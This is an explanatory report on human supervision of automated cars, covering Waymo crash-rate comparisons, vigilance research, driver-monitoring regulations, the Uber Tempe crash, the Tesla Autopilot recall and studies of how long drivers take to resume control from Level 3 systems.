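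Suppose the software makes an error that would cause a crash once in 1,000 hours of driving, and a supervising driver corrects half of these errors. The driver also brakes or swerves unnecessarily once in 50 hours. Over 10,000 hours, the driver prevents five crashes and makes 200 unnecessary interventions. If more than one in 40 of the unnecessary interventions causes a crash of similar severity, the driver does more harm than good.

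Suppose the software improves and makes a dangerous error only once in 10,000 hours, while the driver stays the same. Over 20,000 hours, the driver prevents one crash but still makes 400 unnecessary interventions. If even one of those is harmful, it cancels the benefit. These numbers are invented, and most unnecessary braking is probably harmless. But as the software improves, it takes fewer harmful interventions to outweigh the crashes the driver prevents.

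The calculation also depends on who can intervene, and how. A driver who can only brake will cause different crashes from one who can also swerve. A passenger who can only press a button to request that the car pull over when it is safe can do little harm, because the software still chooses the manoeuvre. This is a reason to give people some kinds of control and not others.

### Crash rates of driverless fleets

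Driverless fleets partly test whether driving software needs someone in the car who can intervene at any moment. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, which opened its driverless taxi service to the public in 2020.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study from Waymo's own safety research, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. It compares the rates of eleven types of crash with human rates based on police reports and mileage records. Jang (2026) reports in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

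The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas. The human miles excluded motorways, where Waymo did not yet run driverless cars.

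Deciding what to count as a crash was difficult because companies had to report almost any contact to the federal regulator, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The three researchers therefore read the reports and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Across all companies, they answered yes or maybe for 22% of 736 crashes.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. For all such crashes, Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

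Waymo's own more recent figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, also on surface streets only. They show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than the human benchmark and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo takes the crashes from its reports to the regulator and publishes the data, so outsiders can check the calculation. It says it has not driven enough miles to test for a difference in deaths alone.

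Waymo's cars have a lower injury-crash rate than human drivers under both baselines, but the size of the difference depends heavily on which baseline is used. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including Oakland, and used police reports without adjustment. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and adjusts for the injury crashes, about a third of the total, that nobody reports to the police. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the risk on the streets its cars use, but it depends on more modelling.

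Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reporting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92% lower. Against newer human-driven cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the average car explains little of the difference.

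Injuries are lower partly because some driverless cars are empty when they crash. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 crashed vehicles had nobody on board. Jang compared crashes above a minimum severity and found that 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, against 66% of those involving human drivers. Among occupied driverless cars, the figure was 44%, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap. They cannot explain the whole reduction in crash rates, because Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

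Jang's comparison also includes companies that do not publish their mileage, so it can show how their cars' crashes differ from those of human drivers but not how often their cars crash. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes among driverless cars than among human drivers, although the result for turning crashes depends more on how a language model classified the reports. In rear-end crashes, the automated car was hit by another vehicle about eight times as often as it hit one, whereas the two are equally common for human drivers.

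Needless braking should also show up in rear-end crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often than into a human-driven car, although the confidence interval just includes no difference. There is therefore no sign that cautious braking has made such crashes more common, but gentler braking might still have prevented some of them.

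All these results compare Waymo with average drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A better test of oversight would be to compare the software alone with the same software under an attentive supervisor. Waymo has modelled an unimpaired driver with their eyes on the conflict, but it says a crash rate for such drivers is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

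Some Waymo cars have supervisors on board, and these cars were involved in 25 of the 89 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered worth reporting to the police. Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot compare the crash rates of supervised and driverless cars. Even with the missing mileage, the comparison could mislead, because supervised cars may well be being used to test new software or new streets.

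The crash reports suggest that supervisors may help. Across all companies in Teoh and colleagues' sample, the automated car was the striking vehicle in 17 of 105 crashes without a driver on board and in 4 of 53 with one. The researchers judged the automated car the likely or possible main contributor in 19 crashes without a driver and 4 with one. Supervisors sometimes braking in time could explain this pattern, but the numbers are small and the companies and streets differ, so it is not strong evidence.

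Waymo's record also does not show how safe other companies' vehicles are. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies do not publish driverless mileage, so their crash rates cannot be known. Tesla has released a mileage figure for its robotaxis in Austin, which carried safety monitors. Boshouwers's *Tesla's Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers* reports that the news site Electrek counted nine crashes in 500,000 miles and estimated a crash rate four times that of human drivers.

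That estimate is uncertain. If only 22% of Tesla's crashes would have been reported to the police, as in Teoh and colleagues' sample, the rate would be about four per million miles, close to their average for human drivers. The share was probably higher, because the regulator raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, just as Tesla's service was starting. Nine crashes are too few for a firm conclusion, but they do not suggest that putting a monitor in the car guarantees a low crash rate.

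The driverless fleets also had human oversight. Waymo's cars can ask a remote worker for information when they meet an unusual situation, which the company says has helped it expand safely. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in 2023, recorded a remote operator or assistant in its driverless crash reports, but the federal database does not show whether that person was advising the car or driving it. Company staff also monitor these fleets centrally and decide which software goes on the road and where the cars may drive. One limit set in advance kept driverless cars off motorways during the IIHS study. The crash rates therefore reflect both the software and the people overseeing it, and the published comparisons do not separate their contributions.

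## How well drivers monitor a system that usually works

The driver of a Level 2 car can prevent a crash only if they are watching when the software fails, and on most trips it doesn't fail. Psychologists studied similar monitoring jobs long before cars could steer themselves.

### Why attention fades

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment prompted by wartime radar operators who missed signals late in their watch. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step a second, and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps. They missed about one in six double jumps in the first half-hour and more than one in four after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

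People also become complacent about a machine because it has been reliable, and they check it less even when they are not tired or bored. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do a simulated flight task by hand while a program monitored the engine gauges. People caught only about a third of the faults the program missed when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing.

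The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reviewed this research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found complacency in air traffic control, in aviation crashes and in the grounding of a passenger ship, and noted that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. Making the software more reliable therefore makes the supervisor worse at detecting its failures. If a car makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, someone who drives 300 hours a year will encounter one about every three years, too rarely to learn to recognize it.

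Supervisors can also lose situation awareness, which is their understanding of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris asked people to make navigation decisions for a car with the help of an expert system, and then made the system fail. People who had left the decisions to the system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide without it. The researchers attributed this to passively receiving answers instead of working them out. A driver can lose awareness this way even while watching the road.

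Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation*, about industrial plants, explains why designers keep leaving people to monitor automation. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. That person must monitor the system, which people do badly, and take over in an emergency, which requires skills that fade without practice. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) applies the argument to Level 2 cars, whose drivers must stay attentive to technology they cannot fully control.

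### What a driver monitor measures

Carmakers try to counter these effects by monitoring the driver. The older method uses a torque sensor in the steering column, which measures twisting force on the wheel. While the software is steering, a small extra pull or resistance suggests that someone is holding the wheel. The sensor does not measure where the driver is looking, so someone reading a phone with one hand hanging from the wheel may pass the check. A light grip may also trigger a warning even when the driver is watching the road.

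The newer method uses a camera that faces the driver. Software estimates which way the head is turned and, if the eyes are visible, where the driver is looking and whether the eyes are closed. This comes closer to measuring attention, but a driver who stares at the road while thinking about something else looks much like one who has noticed the brake lights ahead.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a set of approval rules from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, requires Level 2 cars to check both hands and eyes. Its original text, in force since September 2024, sets the latest moments at which a car travelling above 10 km/h must react to a driver who looks away and does not respond:

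| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do by then |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take back control immediately |
| 18 seconds | Start a response to an unavailable driver, which brings the car to a stop |

When the driver's hands leave the wheel, the system must issue its first request to put them back within 5 seconds, or within 10 if it can confirm that the driver is still watching the road. It must issue a stronger request within another 10 seconds, and the car must begin its response to an unavailable driver within 10 seconds of the stronger request. If the car begins that response more than once in a drive, the driver must not be able to switch the assistance back on until they restart the car.

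These limits are long compared with the time a crash takes to develop. At 30 m/s, a car covers 150 metres in the 5 seconds before it must first ask the driver to look at the road, and 540 metres before it must begin stopping. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances away of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. A two-second limit would catch more of these glances, but it would also produce many more warnings, and drivers tend to ignore constant warnings.

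A driver can also repeatedly look away for just under 5 seconds at a time. The regulation requires manufacturers to address repeated short glances but lets them choose how. A look back at the road must last long enough for the situation, but the minimum is only 200 milliseconds. UNECE acknowledges that such monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", which includes looking at the road while thinking about something else.

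The rules are now moving towards less physical involvement by the driver. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (ETSC, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a UN working party endorsed amendments that allow hands-off driving on motorways and let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. When drivers may take their hands off the wheel, the system has to rely mostly on a camera to check their attention. A formal proposal followed in April. *UN R171* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) reports that it includes stronger monitoring and warnings, and that Norway welcomed the better monitoring but objected that the other changes could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

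Consumer ratings suggest that many manufacturers had not done well at keeping drivers attentive. In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), IIHS, the American insurers' research body, rated the safeguards of 14 Level 2 systems from nine manufacturers. It rated 11 poor, two marginal and one, Lexus's Teammate, acceptable. None earned a good rating, which requires a system to monitor both gaze and hand position, among other things. Alexandra Mueller, who led the programme, told Autobody News that many systems lack reminders early and forceful enough to rouse a driver whose mind is wandering.

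The ratings describe the design of the safeguards, not how many crashes they prevent, and some of the software has changed since. The two Tesla systems ran versions from before the company's December 2023 recall, according to Automotive Fleet. At least one system did well in each category, so manufacturers already know how to build every safeguard IIHS tested, although nobody had put them all in one car.

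### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a modified Volvo with an automated driving system intended to drive its route without help. Because the system was still in development, Uber paid an operator to sit at the wheel, watch the road and intervene in an emergency.

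NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the vehicle's data and its cameras:

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drives at about 71 km/h | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; system classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Classifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
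| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not on the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "unknown object", partly in the lane, and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies a bicycle in its path and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off when the operator steers | Turns the wheel |

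The system detected the woman early enough to stop but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times and operators had reported encountering them.

Uber built in the one-second pause to avoid violent braking for false alarms. When a hazard called for very hard braking, the system waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the pause began. If braking within its limits could not prevent the collision after the pause, the system would only slow gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

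Uber had therefore made the operator the main protection in an emergency. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. In the final three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her phone was streaming a video throughout the trip.

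The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The woman came into a driver's normal field of view 3.9 seconds before impact, and the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop, which left nearly two seconds to react. But that calculation applies to a driver who brakes as soon as they see a person in the road. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so even an attentive operator might have waited to see whether the car would brake.

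Uber's system also switched off two safeguards that came with the standard Volvo, collision warning and automatic emergency braking, because their radar could interfere with its own and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its emergency braking alone avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British track test with a real car and a dummy also found that the braking either avoided the collision or greatly reduced the speed.

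About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The second person's job had been to record events, but that person could also have seen the hazard or noticed the operator's phone. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and nothing in the car responded when she looked away.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and prosecutors later charged her. The NTSB also blamed Uber for weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and a failure to guard against their complacency. Complacency can't be the whole explanation, because the operator chose to start a video. But a company that relies on one person to catch every failure should expect some of its staff to break the rules. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put a second person back in the car, kept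 Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds.

### Tesla's Autopilot and the recall

The operator in Tempe was paid to monitor the car under company rules. About two million ordinary Tesla owners had a similar task when they used Autopilot, a Level 2 system that keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car in front. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after 11 crashes at emergency scenes marked with warning lights, flares or cones.

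Early results showed that checking for hands on the wheel is a weak test of whether a driver is paying attention. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reports that in 11 crashes, the data indicated that drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. Nine of the cars gave no attention alert until the final minute, and four gave none at all.

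NHTSA reviewed 956 reported Tesla crashes and set aside 489, mostly because the data were poor, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. In 145, the car lost grip on a slippery road. In the remaining 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering, and the car left the road with cruise control still on.

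For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been in view. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives these times:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

A car travelling at 30 m/s is 150 metres from a stationary hazard 5 seconds before impact. With the one-second response and hard braking assumed earlier, it stops in 94 metres. More than half of these drivers therefore had time to stop, if they had been watching and had understood that the car would not stop on its own. In a set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

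These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, but NHTSA concluded that the checks did not keep drivers engaged. It called Tesla an outlier among manufacturers for combining weak checks with a system that would run in many conditions. Autopilot also resisted drivers' small steering adjustments and then switched its steering off, which gave drivers who learned this a reason to leave the wheel alone. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and resumed afterwards.

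NHTSA's crash data show that a driver can pass the checks and still miss a hazard that has been in plain view for ten seconds. The data cannot be used to estimate how often supervision fails, because they leave out drivers who noticed a hazard and braked in time. NHTSA also could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla mainly learns of crashes in which airbags or similar devices deploy, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes reported to US police.

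In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, almost all those it had sold in the US with Autopilot. The company disputed NHTSA's analysis but agreed to a software update. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the update made visual alerts more prominent, made the automated steering easier to turn on and off, added further checks, and could suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

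Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars and says owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that NHTSA also tested cars with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

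By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it measures how many cars received the software, not whether drivers watch the road more.

### From the steering wheel to the cabin camera

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also changes lanes and responds to traffic signals. It is still Level 2, so the driver must supervise it constantly. Since 2024 it has monitored the driver's attention mainly with the cabin camera instead of the torque sensor. According to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not work when something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes.

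Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has also suggested that drivers do not always need to watch the road. When someone asked in December 2025 whether they could text while using Full Self-Driving, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state. A driver who reads that reply has less reason to take the camera's warnings seriously, regardless of the instructions in the manual.

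Some owners now try to defeat the driver-monitoring system. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes drivers who post videos of themselves sleeping, gaming and watching television while the car drives. NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Digital Trends mentions reports of owners who fooled the camera with plastic doll heads. The videos don't show how common this is among Tesla drivers, and some may be staged. But any genuine video of a sleeping driver shows that the system failed to catch closed eyes, which are much easier to detect than a wandering mind.

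On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past cones and flares into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. When Digital Trends reported the crash, nobody had independently confirmed that the system was active.

NHTSA has two open investigations of Full Self-Driving. One, opened in October 2025, covers about 2.9 million cars and more than 50 reports of traffic violations. The other, which moved to a more advanced stage in March 2026, covers 3.2 million cars. It is examining whether the system detects when glare, dust or other conditions impair its cameras' view, and whether it then warns the driver. Without a warning, the driver has to look through the windscreen and judge how much the cameras can pick up, which is difficult even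 for someone paying full attention. In Europe, the Dutch regulator provisionally approved the system in April 2026, and Germany has since backed approval across the EU.

Two crashes involving Ford cars show that the problem is not limited to Tesla. BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while it monitors their attention. In early 2024, cars using it hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Neither driver tried to brake, CBT News reports. NTSB (2026) concluded that both had relied too much on the system. The San Antonio driver was probably looking at the car's navigation screen, according to the findings quoted by Collision Repair Mag, and the Philadelphia driver was drunk, speeding and probably using a phone.

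The NTSB found that Ford's monitoring did not effectively prevent distraction. Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation* reports that such systems cannot distinguish a driver looking at the road from one holding up a phone in front of their face.

### Whether better monitoring keeps drivers engaged

Supporters of driver monitoring can reply that all these cases involve bad monitors, and they would be partly right. A car could refuse to offer assistance when its camera cannot see the driver's eyes, so drivers could not use sunglasses or tape to get around monitoring. The original UN regulation is less strict. If the car temporarily cannot detect where the driver is looking, it must not leave its lane, but it may continue to steer. Regulators could tighten this rule. The NTSB has asked for federal performance standards and for monitors that detect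 distraction better.

However, drivers also learn what each monitor measures and how to satisfy it. In an IIHS study published in 2024, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings. They typically responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel. This satisfied the torque sensor and stopped the warning from escalating, but drivers could do it without looking up. In a separate interview study summarised by Mukherjee and colleagues, 103 Tesla users said the check for hands on the wheel was easy to get around or misunderstand. Both studies concern this older kind of sensor, and gaze monitors are harder to fool. Drivers can still fool them by holding up a phone, sometimes without meaning to.

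Better monitoring probably helps most with drivers who mean to supervise but reach for a phone or look at a screen for too long. An early warning brings their eyes back to the road, and the prospect of losing the feature discourages the habit. Monitoring does less to stop people who set out to cheat, though locking them out would limit the damage. Current cameras do little to help drivers who are looking at the road but thinking about something else, and a reliable system leads to this kind of inattention even when drivers don't misuse it.

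Another approach is to leave the driver some of the driving. In the simulator study by George and colleagues, one mode let the driver and the software steer together, each sensing the other's force through the wheel. Another switched the steering back and forth between them. Drivers felt less in control when the automation resisted them and more in control when it gently guided the wheel in the direction they intended. A driver who is always steering a little has to keep looking where the car is going, but also has to do some of the work that people buy these systems to avoid.

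The experiment cannot show whether sharing the steering with software keeps drivers alert for long. Its 24 participants drove for about 14 minutes in total, knew that the software might fail, and experienced a failure on every automated run.

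## How control passes from the system to the driver

In a takeover, the driving task passes from the system to a person in the vehicle, whether the system prompts it or the person decides to step in. A Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching the road already when something goes wrong, but a Level 3 driver may be reading email, so the car has to alert them and keep driving until they are ready.

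### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a Level 3 car is on a motorway at 95 km/h while its driver watches a film on the central screen. Roadworks ahead have removed the lane markings the system needs. The takeover starts when the system detects that it is approaching the limit of what it can handle and issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a message. The time from the request until the car reaches that limit is called the time budget.

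The driver hears the sound, looks up from the film, puts both hands on the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals. They also have to take in the cones ahead, the traffic merging to the left and the van coming up in the mirror before they can choose between braking and changing lanes. These steps overlap, and a driver can easily be holding the wheel before knowing what to do.

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first real input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, gives the usual thresholds as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Some experiments measure only until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button, which produces shorter times. The review cites two studies in which the time drivers took to get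 ready at the controls hardly changed between situations, perhaps because that movement is mostly a reflex. Hands on the wheel are therefore a poor sign that the driver has understood the situation.

Driving well again takes even longer. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* calls this phase stabilisation, and describes an experiment in which some drivers braked but did nothing else to avoid a collision. Other researchers found that drivers could hardly stabilise at all in some situations, and recommended that the car stop in those situations without issuing a takeover request. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. At 95 km/h, a car travels more than 900 metres in 35 seconds.

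### How long drivers take

Most early experiments measured how fast drivers reacted in an emergency. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied ordinary takeovers instead, such as those before a motorway exit. Twenty-six people drove a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), reading a newspaper in one session and monitoring the system in another. They took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control, and their times were longer and more varied when they had been reading. Stanton told the University of Southampton that designers should accommodate the whole range of times instead of the average.

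*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017), by the same group, compared the simulator with real roads. Twelve drivers used Tesla's Autopilot on two English motorways, with a safety driver in the passenger seat. Their median takeover time was 3.08 seconds, against 4.56 in the simulator, and the slowest took 15.41 seconds. Real traffic may have made people quicker, but the controls also differed. Drivers in the simulator had to press a touchscreen button, whereas those in the Tesla could simply brake or turn the wheel. The road group had also taken extra driver training.

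Requests in both experiments came every 30 to 45 seconds, so participants had little time to stop paying attention to the road. Someone whose Level 3 car has driven for an hour without a request could well be slower to respond.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest summary of this research, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, which had a mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The standard deviation and range describe differences between experimental conditions, not between individual drivers. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they may not have needed 20 seconds.

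Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which is a better guide to cause and effect:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something else, with hands free | +0.29 s |
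| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Any request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound or vibration instead of a visual one* | −1.41 s |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Drivers given a longer time budget check the mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over, so takeover time partly measures what drivers choose to do. A quick takeover can therefore indicate an emergency, and some studies found that the fastest responses came with dangerously hard braking or steering. *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) likewise found that earlier requests led to safer responses. Age had no consistent effect on takeover time.

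These averages probably make ordinary drivers look better than they are. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, so many of them had practised. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded. Only five of the studies used a real car.

The fastest responses come from company test drivers. Eriksson and colleagues cite a Google figure of 0.84 seconds, based on 272 events, and Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers. These drivers are paid to watch for failures, so neither figure indicates how quickly someone watching a film will respond.

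### Why the slowest drivers matter most

Liang and colleagues report that most drivers typically take over in a fairly similar time, while a minority take much longer. Crashes are most likely among these slower drivers.

*Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* provides figures for a rough calculation. Across about 300 takeovers from a Level 3 system, the mean was 3.98 seconds, the standard deviation 1.85 and the slowest 16.30. If the times follow a log-normal curve, a common choice for skewed reaction times, that mean and standard deviation imply the following:

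| Time available | Share of drivers too slow | Late takeovers per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 41% | 4,100 |
| 7 s | 6.7% | 670 |
| 10 s | 1.1% | 106 |
| 15 s | 0.06% | 6 |

A symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put only about 6 drivers in 10,000 beyond 10 seconds, compared with 106 under the skewed curve. Even the skewed curve may underestimate how often drivers take very long. It predicts a time of 16.30 seconds or longer about once in 3,000 takeovers, but one occurred in about 300.

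Giving drivers more time reduces late takeovers more than making them faster. If a better alarm took half a second off every driver's takeover time, the number of late takeovers at 10 seconds would fall from 106 to about 79. Allowing 15 seconds instead would cut it to 6. The gain from allowing more time would be smaller in practice, because drivers take longer when they can, and Liang and colleagues warn that people may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They propose adapting the time allowed to each driver by adding a buffer to a predicted takeover time. The car would then have to predict which driver is about to be slow, and wrong predictions would do the most harm in the slowest cases, such as when a driver has fallen asleep.

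### The rule for Level 3 cars

International rules require the car to cope on its own when a driver is slow to take over. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* covers the approval of automated lane keeping systems, a form of Level 3 driving for motorways and similar roads. It came into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records the amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes.

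A takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. UNECE notes that the car must also immediately suspend whatever the driver was doing on its built-in displays, such as watching a film. This does not stop a video playing on the driver's own phone.

If the system knows about an event in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver does not respond. If the event is unexpected, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. Within four seconds of the start of the demand, the warning must become stronger and include vibration or another signal the driver can feel. The system continues to drive throughout, and must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent.

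If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car can begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop. It normally waits at least 10 seconds after the demand, but may start immediately after a severe failure. During the manoeuvre, it turns on the hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 while braking at that rate, so it can travel more than half a kilometre after the demand before it stops.

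The regulation also requires the car to keep checking that the driver is in the seat, belted and able to respond. The car judges whether the driver can respond from signs such as blinking and head movements. The driver may look away from the road but must stay awake.

Safety therefore does not depend on a fast driver when the system detects that it has reached its limit. By the earlier calculation, about one driver in 100 would not respond within 10 seconds, and the car would then start to slow down. A driver who responds too soon may be in more danger. Someone who grabs the wheel and steers after two seconds ends the automated driving before they have understood the road ahead, and loses most of the protection that the remaining eight seconds would have given. The regulation keeps emergency braking available after a takeover, but does not require drivers to show that they can drive steadily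 again.

Few cars on sale in late 2026 put any of this into practice. Mercedes-Benz was the first to meet the UN rules and sold its Drive Pilot in Germany from May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. It worked at up to 60 km/h, later 95 km/h, and only in suitable conditions. This year's updated S-Class and EQS came without it because demand was weak and production was expensive. Mercedes is working on a successor for speeds up to 130 km/h but has given no date.

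Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that the American version of Mercedes's system was the only certified Level 3 system available to US drivers. It cost $2,500 a year and worked in clear daylight at up to 40 mph (64 km/h) on parts of the motorways in California and Nevada. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is also dropping its system from the 7 Series with this year's update, and that Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025.

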